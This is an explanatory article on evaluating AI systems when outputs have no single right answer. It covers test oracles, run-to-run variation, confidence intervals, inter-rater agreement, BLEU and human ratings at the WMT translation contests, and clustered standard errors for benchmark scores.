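# Evaluating AI systems without pass/fail tests: reference datasets, human preference judgements and statistics

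## Why some outputs cannot be marked right or wrong, and what is used instead

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. A typical automated test is an assertion, a line of code that compares an output with an expected value and reports a pass or a fail. For example, a function that adds two and two passes only if it returns 4. But if a tenant asks a large language model, an AI system that generates text, to summarise a two-page letter from a landlord about a rent increase, there is no single expected value to compare the output with. Hundreds of different summaries would be acceptable, some better than others, and the model may write a different one tomorrow.

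In translation, conversation, report writing and parts of programming, people who evaluate AI systems encounter outputs that cannot be marked right or wrong. Many of their methods for handling these outputs come from outside software testing. They collect approved examples, ask people which output is better, and treat scores as estimates from a sample.

### The test oracle

A test oracle is whatever is used to decide whether an output is correct, such as an expected value, a rule or a person. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides every test into four parts (the input, the program, the output and the oracle) and describes the oracle as the difficult one. Its running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function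 returns "false" for 1900, checking that answer requires the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. That rule is easy to look up, but the oracle problem is that for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The check "equals 4" is both. Suppose a tester writes one good summary of the letter and requires the model's output to match it word for word. This check is sound, because anything that passes is a good summary, but incomplete, because it rejects nearly every other good summary. If the tester instead requires only that the summary mention the new rent and the date, more good summaries pass, but so do bad ones that contain both facts. Partial checks like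 this are worth having because they catch some failures with little effort, but they cannot rank two summaries that both pass.

### Where the assertion breaks down

Three separate difficulties are at work in the letter example, and they call for different remedies.

One reason some outputs cannot be marked right or wrong is that many answers are acceptable. The *Test Oracle* entry in Ministry of Testing's glossary for software testers contrasts the question of who was the first president of the USA, which has a clear oracle (a way to tell whether an answer is correct), with a request for a summary, which has none. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that what counts as acceptable can also depend on who is asking, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different replies to the same query. An assertion can sometimes still work when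 there are many right answers. In each experiment in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the code, all fully correct, which differed in variable names, layout and comments. A comparison of the text would have rejected nearly all of them. A test that runs the code can ignore such differences, but a summary cannot be run.

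Quality also comes in degrees. A summary can leave out a minor point, or get the tone slightly wrong, and still be useful. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) noted in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* that testing tools often compute a score, such as similarity to an approved output on a scale from 0 to 1, and then use a threshold to convert it to a pass or fail. This discards most of the information about quality. With a threshold of 0.70, a summary scoring 0.69 fails, while one scoring 0.71 passes and counts for as much as one scoring 0.99.

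Finally, the same input can give different outputs on different runs. Language models usually choose each next word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable option, so in theory the output should never change, but in practice it does. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 outputs included 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The outputs differed because the load on the server varied. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers. The order can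 slightly change the total, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally probable words.

Such differences can change verdicts as well as wording. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, on 500 software problems. Automated tests determined whether each problem was solved, so every task had a clear oracle. They ran each of twelve configurations ten times. The share of solved problems differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the configuration, and temperature 0 did not remove the spread. Results on single tasks can vary more than the total, because gains and losses partly cancel. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, compared two equivalent runs at temperature 0 and found that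 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other.

Engineers can remove at least the part of this variation that comes from the server. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical texts with modified software, but a batch of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Even if a model writes the same summary every time, somebody still has to decide whether the summary is good.

Even when every answer has a clear mark and never changes, a test score is still an estimate. Say that a model answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. A buyer wants to know how often the model will be right on all questions of that kind, and the 100 questions are only a sample of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test scores in general this way.

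### What evaluators use instead

An assertion contains an expected value, a comparison and a verdict. Evaluators have found a substitute for each.

A reference dataset, or gold set, replaces the single expected value. It is a fixed set of inputs with answers or example outputs that people have approved, such as 200 letters, each with a summary by a competent writer. Evaluators measure how close an output comes to the reference instead of requiring the two to be equal. They use a formula, a human reader or a model judge, which is an AI model that grades outputs. This only partly fixes the problem with exact matching, because a good summary that takes a different approach from the reference can still score badly.

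In a preference judgement, a person reads two or more outputs and states which is better, without any standard of correctness. Each output is compared with another output instead of an expected value. This is useful when nobody can describe the perfect summary, for example. However, the result is only relative, so if two summaries are both poor, the preferred one is still poor.

Evaluators use statistical summaries in place of a right-or-wrong verdict. They report an average over many items or runs, with a range that expresses its uncertainty. Sometimes they also report the full distribution of scores, since an average of 70 can come from uniformly fair summaries or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones. In the 2026 version of their paper, Dobslaw and colleagues argue for treating correctness as "a distribution of outcomes rather than a binary property". They examined six popular open-source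 testing tools and found that none had an explicit way to combine repeated runs of the same input, such as requiring a stated share of them to pass.

The substitutes also differ in what justifies a verdict. Mughal and Bilal propose asking of any oracle what one would cite to defend its decision. For a reference dataset, one would cite the approved output and the people who approved it. For a preference judgement, one would cite the judge's opinion. A statistical summary has only the authority of the individual marks it combines. The term "model judge" does not specify which justification applies, because such a judge may be applying written criteria or relying on what it learned in training.

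### How far chance can move a score

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates that is due to sampling alone. For a proportion p measured on n independent items, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 80 correct answers out of 100, this gives √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about 72% to about 88%. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. With 320 correct out of 400, the interval would still run from about 76% to about 84%. Other formulas apply when questions come in related groups or when two systems answer the same questions.

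The 95% describes the method that produced the interval. If an evaluator repeatedly drew new sets of 100 questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Jerzy Neyman, who devised the method, stressed that this is a property of a long series of intervals and not of any one of them. The result does not mean there is a 95% probability that the model's true accuracy lies between 72% and 88%, or that 95% of repeat scores will fall in that range. A second set of questions also has sampling error, so its score would fall inside the first interval only about 83% of the time on average.

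Trained researchers also get this wrong. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) describe a 2014 survey in which researchers endorsed, on average, more than three of six false statements about confidence intervals and did not clearly outperform students who had never had a statistics lecture. Critics replied that some of the statements were defensible.

The simple formula is also an approximation, and a poor one for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of test results for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails at extreme scores. If a model answers 20 out of 20 correctly, its standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain to be 100%. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the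 Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids this problem. The Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and from about 71% to 87% for 80 out of 100, so little changes in the running example.

A more serious problem is that the interval covers only the random variation from choosing questions, and does so only if its assumptions hold. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that rewording the prompt, changing the temperature or switching the model judge can shift results enough to reverse a ranking, and that standard intervals ignore these effects. Adding questions makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around a number that a different prompt would have changed.

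### Agreement between judges

When the oracle is a person, evaluators need to know whether another person would have given the same verdict. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent judges give the same verdict on the same item. Suppose two people each read 100 pairs of summaries and choose the better one in each pair, and they make the same choice on 70 pairs. Their raw agreement is 70%, but two people choosing by coin toss would agree on 50% of the pairs on average, because they would both pick the first summary a quarter of the time and both pick the second a quarter of the time.

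Kappa is a measure that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest agreement beyond chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest considering disagreement instead. The two judges disagreed on 30% of the pairs, which is 0.6 times the 50% expected by chance. By convention, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", but *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses these labels, calls the categories arbitrary.

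Kappa depends on how chance agreement is calculated. Treating chance as a fair coin toss suits a choice between two summaries shown in random order. When one verdict is much more common than the other, many researchers prefer Cohen's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from how often each judge gave each verdict. Versions that use the judges' own rates can give a low score despite high agreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* (2026), a health-care study, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item with a kappa of 0.027. Almost every rating was identical, so the formula put chance agreement at nearly 97% too, and the raters' agreement barely exceeded it. For a two-way choice, the coin-toss version would give 0.94 for the same 97% agreement. A kappa therefore means little unless the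 raw agreement and the version of the formula are reported with it.

Low agreement between judges is also ambiguous because it can have different causes. If the judges were careless or the instructions vague, better training will help. But one judge may prefer short summaries and the other thorough ones, in which case both may have done the work well.

### Reliability and validity

Standard errors and kappa both bear on reliability, the degree to which a measurement gives the same result under different conditions. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. A measurement can be perfectly reliable and have almost no validity. If evaluators scored summaries by counting their words, their counts would all agree and kappa would be 1, but the scores would have almost nothing to do with whether the tenant understood the letter.

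Real cases are less obvious. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written by Keller, Steed and Bergman for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a benchmark that measures accuracy on maths problems but is used to support claims about mathematical reasoning. Adding questions would narrow the interval around the accuracy but would not make it a better measure of reasoning. Similarly, an evaluator can measure very precisely how close a summary of the letter is to a reference summary, or whether readers prefer it, without learning whether it is good. That requires evidence from outside the score, such as whether tenants who read only the summary paid the right rent on the right date.

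## Machine translation: reference translations and professional ratings

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one language into another. Almost every sentence has several good translations, so researchers needed alternatives to pass/fail tests long before chatbots existed. They have measured how closely a system's output matches a professional's translation, asked people which of several translations is best, and paid linguists to mark every error.

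Much of this work has taken place at WMT, a yearly contest that began as a workshop in 2006 and became a conference in 2016. The organisers collect recent texts, and companies and research groups submit machine translations of them. The organisers also commission professional translations, known as references. Raters usually score these alongside the machine translations, so WMT has years of data on the quality of its references.

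### BLEU

In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU, a formula that scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes BLEU as n-gram precision weighted by a brevity penalty, where an n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. BLEU was the field's main automatic score for well over a decade, and WMT still computes it as a baseline.

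Suppose that the landlord's letter about the rent increase is in German and contains the sentence "Der Vermieter erhöht die Miete zum 1. März". Without punctuation, the reference and two machine translations are:

- Reference: the landlord will raise the rent on the first of March
- Translation A: the landlord will lower the rent on the first of March
- Translation B: from the first of March the landlord is putting the rent up

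Translation A reverses the meaning. Translation B is correct.

The calculation starts with four precisions, one for each n-gram length from one to four words. Each is the share of the translation's n-grams of that length that also occur in the reference.

| Sequence length | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 10 of 11 | 8 of 12 |
| 2 words | 8 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| 3 words | 6 of 9 | 2 of 10 |
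| 4 words | 4 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

These counts are "clipped", which means an n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, a translation consisting of the word "the" eleven times would have perfect single-word precision. The reference contains "the" three times, so the clipped precision is 3/11.

The next step is to multiply the four precisions and take the fourth root, which gives a geometric mean of 0.70 for Translation A and 0.29 for Translation B. If any of the four precisions is zero, so is the geometric mean. A good translation that shares no four-word sequence with the reference therefore scores zero, unless the software applies a correction called smoothing.

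Precision takes no account of what a translation leaves out. The four words "the first of March" would have perfect precision, because all their n-grams are in the reference. BLEU therefore multiplies the geometric mean by a brevity penalty. If the translation has c words and the reference has r words, the penalty is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. For four words against eleven it is e^(−1.75), or about 0.17. The full formula is

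BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Neither A nor B is shorter than the reference, so neither receives a brevity penalty. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the translation that misinforms the tenant scores 70 and the correct one scores 29.

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets. It totals n-gram counts over all the sentences, and each sentence can have several references. Over thousands of sentences, a bad system misses far more of the reference's words than a good one, and accidents like the one above partly cancel. But they don't cancel if one system consistently paraphrases more freely than another, because the freer system then loses points on every sentence.

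Lavie and colleagues pooled results from 14 language pairs (each a source and a target language) to calculate how large a difference in BLEU between two systems has to be to be statistically significant, and how large for human raters to find a significant difference too. A difference of 0.87 points gave an 80% chance of statistical significance in BLEU. An 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference required 3.0 points, so a gap of one or two points can be statistically significant in BLEU without reflecting a difference in quality that human raters would find.

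Later metrics compare translations less strictly. The metric chrF compares sequences of characters, so the right word with a different ending is penalised less. BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare a language model's numerical representations of words, which gives credit for synonyms. COMET and MetricX are models trained on past human ratings to predict new ones. Some versions of these trained metrics use only the source text and the translation, which translation researchers call quality estimation.

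### From rankings to marked errors

Human rating methods have changed as often as the formulas. *FiRE* (2026), a paper on ranking translations, describes the datasets that WMT collected between 2008 and 2016. Annotators saw five translations of a sentence next to a reference and ranked them from best to worst, so these preference judgements are only relative.

WMT then moved to direct assessment, in which an annotator gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. The scores show how far apart two translations are in quality, but not what is wrong with either, and one annotator may give a 62 to a translation that another would give a 75.

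In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator marks each stretch of text that contains an error, assigns the error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and rates it minor or major. A formula then subtracts points for each error, generally 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a translation with no errors scores 0. In the rent example, an annotator would presumably mark "lower" as a major mistranslation and find no errors in Translation B. The scores would then be −5 and 0, which reverses BLEU's ranking.

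MQM is slow to apply and raters need training to use it. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) count 8 categories and 36 subcategories in the core version and about 200 subcategories in the full one. They complain that some of these overlap and that the scheme has no category for common faults such as tautology in Russian.

Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT adopted in 2024, is a compromise. The annotator marks errors as minor or major without naming a category, then gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. In 2025 the scale had the labels "broken" at 0, "flawed" at 33, "good" at 66 and "perfect" at 100. The ranking uses only the score, but marking errors first should make the annotator score more carefully. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) compared ESA with the contest's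 previous form of direct assessment. ESA divided the systems into 37% more clusters with half as many annotations. A cluster is a group of systems whose ratings do not differ clearly from one another but do differ clearly from those of the groups above and below.

The choice of raters matters as much as the rating form. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators use MQM to mark errors in the output of the top systems from WMT's 2020 contest, for English to German and Chinese to English. The translators could see the whole document. They ranked the systems in a substantially different order from WMT's crowd workers, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics outperformed the crowd workers when measured against the professionals' ratings, so human judgement is not necessarily a better test oracle than a formula.

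### Where human references rank

In 2024, Kocmi and colleagues evaluated translations from 28 participants, eight large language models and four online translation services. Professional annotators rated them using Error Span Annotation (ESA). The human reference was in the top cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs, and the most successful machine system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, won in 9.

Kocmi and colleagues took the references' high rankings as a sign that ESA works well. In doing so, they assumed that a professional translation ought to win, which is the question at issue. They did have separate evidence for one of the language pairs in which the reference fell short. Before the contest, they checked the references with an automatic error finder that uses GPT-4, and the Russian and Hindi references got the lowest scores. The agency that supplied the Russian translations improved them, while the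 Hindi agency insisted that its translations were flawless. Months later, the human raters put the Hindi reference in the third cluster. The check was far from perfect, since it did not flag the Ukrainian reference, which also missed the top cluster.

MQM ratings from the same contest ranked the references lower. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT's MQM data for 2022 to 2024. The reference came first in 5 of 6 language pairs across 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. That year, the two German references WMT had commissioned placed 6th and 9th of 19 entries, and the Spanish one placed 8th of 15. All three had been in the top cluster under ESA. The two results can both be true, because an entry with the eighth-best average can still be statistically tied with the best. But they show that "in the top cluster" is a weak claim when raters can barely tell the leading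 entries apart.

The organisers deliberately made the 2025 contest harder. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 systems, 36 of them submitted by participants. For news, social media and speech, where they had enough material to choose from, they used a model to predict from the source text alone which documents systems would translate worst, and kept those. They took English news only from opinion pieces, which tend to have more complex language. Annotators then rated the half of the passages for which the systems' translations differed most. They used ESA for 14 language pairs, with two ratings of each passage, and MQM for the other two.

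Human references reached the top cluster in 6 of the 15 language pairs that had one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group of machine systems for 14 of 16. These are six of the results for translation out of English, each with 19 entries in the human evaluation:

| Target language | Reference's score | Best machine score | Reference's rank | Correlation between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
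| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 | 0.36 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 | 0.23 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because the raters and systems differed between rows. Professionals were still well ahead in Icelandic and well behind in Russian.

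The last column shows how closely different raters' scores for the same passages correlated, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. For Chinese, where the reference did worst, the correlation was only 0.23. This weakens the result, but less than it may seem. Each entry's average came from about 400 ratings, so much of the noise in individual ratings cancels out. Like kappa, a correlation can also be low simply because nearly all the translations are good. The highest correlation, 0.96, was for Egyptian Arabic, where many systems scored close to 0 and a few scored over 70.

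Kocmi and colleagues offer other explanations for the references' fall in 2025. Raters may have preferred the machines' style or choice of words. The professionals' translations also weren't checked as thoroughly as a published novel or a sworn legal translation would be. "Human reference" here means one commissioned translation, possibly done in a hurry, so the results don't show how machines would compare with the best that human translators can do.

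The result for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, does not make sense under any meaning of "reference". The human translation scored 9.6 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.8, with a correlation between raters of 0.17. Either the reference was close to useless or something was wrong with the ratings, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

For 2026 the organisers changed the human evaluation again, announcing a "contrastive" evaluation that would cover every submitted system except obviously bad outliers (WMT, 2026). In previous years they had used automatic metrics to decide which systems people would rate. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes the method, in which an annotator rates several translations at once. This brings back part of the old five-way ranking while keeping the marked errors and the scores. It should help to separate close competitors, because a strict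 annotator is equally strict with all the translations on the screen. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems for the 2026 evaluation.

### What more careful raters find

If leading systems and professionals are about equally good, the result may depend on errors that a hurried rater doesn't notice. Popov and colleagues tested this on English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 contest. They had 13 professional translators rate the human reference and the seven best systems' translations of 497 passages. The translators used a new protocol with ten main error categories, five levels of severity, and separate scores for accuracy (faithfulness to the source) and fluency (how naturally the text reads). A second group of in-house evaluators rated the translations with ESA. They were native Russian speakers with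 good English but didn't need a translation degree.

WMT's own annotators had spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage and marked an average of 0.65 errors in it. The in-house group spent about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. The professionals spent more than six minutes and marked 4.66. The extra work made the systems easier to tell apart. On these passages, WMT's scores separated the eight entries into two clusters, one containing seven entries, while the in-house group's scores gave six clusters and the professionals' gave seven.

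The groups also disagreed about where the errors were. The professionals marked 65% of the errors that the in-house group found. The in-house group marked 52% of the errors that the professionals found, and WMT's annotators marked only 21%. The professionals appear to have marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators found, but this figure is inflated because the calculation counts a passage as 100% covered if WMT's annotators marked nothing in it, which was often the case. Even the professionals, the best-qualified group, missed about a third of what the in-house evaluators considered errors, so no group's list of errors is complete.

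When accuracy and fluency were scored separately, two machine systems beat the human reference translation on accuracy but not on fluency. For accuracy, Dubformer's system scored 83.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.4 and the reference 80.8. For fluency, the reference scored 87.1, Dubformer 84.1 and Claude 78.8. When Popov and colleagues averaged the two scores, the reference and Dubformer were practically equal, at 83.9 each. When they counted penalties as MQM does, Dubformer and Claude both ranked above the reference, because most major errors are errors of accuracy. All these rankings use the same annotations, so the order at the top depends on how much weight fluency gets, which could reasonably differ between a medical leaflet and a novel.

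The groups in this experiment differed in qualifications, time and, for the professionals, protocol, so it can't show how much each difference contributed. It also covers only one language pair. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system was one of the eight, although it finished in the middle. Still, the in-house group and WMT's annotators used nearly the same procedure and got very different results, which suggests that the people and the time they take matter more than the procedure.

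### What a reference can still measure

A similarity score is highest for the reference itself, since only an exact copy can score 100, so using it to measure quality assumes that no translation is better than the reference. This did little harm while systems were much worse than professionals, because translations closer to the reference were usually better. But for English to Chinese in 2025, ten machine systems had higher average ratings than the reference. If one of them had copied the reference, its BLEU score would have risen to 100 but its average rating would have fallen.

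References also contain mistakes. In the WMT data that Kim and colleagues examined, annotators had marked at least one error in between 19% and 87% of the reference passages, depending on the language pair. To test how such errors affect automatic scores, they scored a machine translation against a good reference, damaged the reference in one of seven ways, and scored the same translation again. The damage ranged from typing errors to a reversed negation or a different person's name. A sensible metric should give the translation a lower score against the damaged reference, or at least not a higher one.

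For most kinds of damage to the references, the metrics behaved as they should in over 90% of cases. Changed names caused the most trouble. With a wrong name in the reference, the two strongest trained metrics, MetricX and XCOMET, gave the unchanged translation a higher score in 23% and 27% of cases. Wrong names also reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine systems. The chrF scores rose in 98% of cases, by an average of 43 points, which is harder to believe because changing a name in the reference should normally reduce its overlap with an unchanged translation. The way the altered references were made may be responsible, so the finding about names should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

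Evidence for keeping reference translations comes from WMT's 2025 contest for metrics, which runs beside its contest for translation systems. Lavie and colleagues compared scores from dozens of automatic methods with human ratings and concluded in their title that "References Still Help". The simple reference-based metrics YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore came first, second and third at judging which of two translations of a passage was better, or whether they were equal. They matched the human rater on 55% to 56% of pairs, while GPT-4.1, judging without a reference, matched on 49%. But GPT-4.1 came first at judging which of two systems was better overall, with an agreement score of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for BLEU.

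Those comparisons mix the effect of the reference with many other differences between the methods. Methods that entered in two versions, with and without the reference, provide a cleaner test. TASER, a judge that uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3, agreed with the rater on 50% of pairs of translations without the reference and 55% with it. For MetricX-25, the figures were 52% and 54%. Both also ranked whole systems better with the reference. The gains are modest, but they are averages over 14 language pairs, including those with poor references.

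How much a reference helps depends on its quality. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which raters had put the reference alone at the top with three in which it had ranked low. BLEU's agreement with human rankings of systems was 0.15 lower for the three pairs with poor references, and YiSi-1's was 0.16 lower. Several model judges that never saw the reference agreed with the raters better on those three pairs, by up to 0.20, so the pairs were not harder to judge in general.

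BLEU did well partly because hardly anyone tries to maximise it any more. Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers used scores from XCOMET and a model judge as its training signal, came first in the 2025 automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it much lower in many of them. The same had happened in 2024 to Unbabel's Tower-70B, which used COMET to choose between candidate translations. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that might have been trained on metrics, an older version of COMET improved from 0.71 to 0.77 and matched BLEU, whose score hardly changed. They advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

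A reference can also supply information missing from the source text, whether or not it is the best translation. For the speech passages in 2025, systems received the video and an automatic transcript that contained errors. The translators working from Czech first corrected the transcript by watching the video, so their references were more accurate wherever the transcript was ambiguous. A metric that compares a translation only with the faulty transcript cannot recover the speaker's words.

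In another example, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Quality estimation metrics mostly have no information about which variety the reader wanted, so a fluent translation into the wrong one can score well. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic ranking for this pair, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 78.5 for the human reference. A reference is useful in cases like this because it shows what the reader asked for, even if its wording may not be the best possible.

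Some developers have stopped using references. In *North Small Translate* (2026), a team at Cohere reports that trained metrics such as XCOMET and MetricX no longer match human ratings well. The team had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge its translations without references, scoring faithfulness and fluency separately. The team also says the top systems have mostly "solved" WMT24++, a widely used set of reference translations from English into 55 languages and dialects. On a set like that, a difference of a few points in similarity to the references may reflect little more than wording.

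The organisers of the 2026 metrics contest kept references but changed how they made them. According to WMT (2026), the references would be machine translations that either people had corrected or software had selected and reviewed. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues built a set of the second kind, called pseudo-references, and the organisers entered it in the human evaluation under its own name so that raters would score it like any other system. These methods may well produce references with fewer errors, but they also create a new bias. A corrected machine translation will resemble the output of the system that drafted it, so a similarity score will favour that system and others like it.

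*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), by Kim, Park and Kim, describes a model judge that works without references. The judge gave corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3 among the 2026 entries, and gave translations that people had written from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The corrected versions may be more polished. But machine translations tend to follow the structure of the source closely, so the judge may instead be penalising human translators for rephrasing more freely. Kim, Park and Kim point out that only human ratings can decide between these explanations.

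## Error bars for a benchmark score: Anthropic's 2024 proposal and its critics

WMT's organisers test whether the gap between two translation systems is larger than chance would produce. Most developers of language models don't do this. They run a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and publish its average score, often with the highest score in bold. Ian Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) that only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks included any statistical tests.

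In November 2024, Evan Miller of Anthropic proposed a remedy in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, using statistical methods already standard in other sciences. Miller treats an evaluation as an experiment whose questions come from a much larger population of questions. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Anthropic's summary for general readers, calls this population the "question universe". The population is hypothetical, because benchmark authors usually write or collect questions instead of drawing them at random from a longer list.

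### The standard error of one score

Miller writes a model's score on question i as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the average score the model would get if it answered the question many times, and εᵢ is the luck of one particular answer. For n independent questions with an average score of s̄, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

When every score is 0 or 1, the general formula for the standard error gives almost exactly √(p(1 − p)/n), the simple formula for a proportion. The two differ when answers can earn partial marks. Suppose every answer on a 100-question test earned half marks. The general formula gives a standard error of zero, but the formula for proportions gives 5 percentage points, the same as for 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Miller points out that Meta used the formula for proportions on fractional scores in its Llama 3 report, so some of its intervals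 were too wide.

Miller recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error next to every score. Some companies now show error bars, but Arawjo complains that they mostly plot one standard error either side of the score, often without a label. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, though readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. A 95% interval would be about twice as long.

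### Questions that come in groups

The formula above assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Ten such questions provide less information than ten questions about ten passages. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

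SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ).

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If the model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products mostly cancel and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on real tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. Because precision depends on the square root of the number of questions, the test was only as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions. On MGSM, which contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was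 only 1.1 times as large, so the size of the correction can't be guessed from the test's format.

A shortcut from survey research estimates the size of the effect. If every group has m questions and the correlation between scores in the same group is ρ, grouping multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For an invented test with 50 passages, ten questions on each and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, so the 500 questions give about as much precision as 135 independent ones.

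Qiu (2026) tested this on real results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. The benchmarks included GSM-Symbolic, which has many variants of each maths problem, all made from the same template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded a small maths model's score on each set. When the 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

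Clustered methods work less well when there are few groups. With ten templates, an interval calculated by resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time. Qiu also drew sets of 40 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 software projects. With tasks from two projects, the same method succeeded 53% of the time, and with tasks from one project it never did, because a single project contains no information about how much projects differ. Qiu then estimated the correlation from earlier results, such as other systems' published scores, and used it to widen the ordinary interval. The widened intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time in the designs with few sources.

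### Reducing the luck in each answer

The variance of a benchmark score has two parts:

Var(s̄) = (Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]) / n.

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model. E[σᵢ²] is the average variance from randomness in the model's answers to the same question. Adding questions reduces the contribution of both terms to the variance of the benchmark score. If no new questions are available, the evaluator can ask each question K times and average the scores, which divides E[σᵢ²] by K but does not change Var(x).

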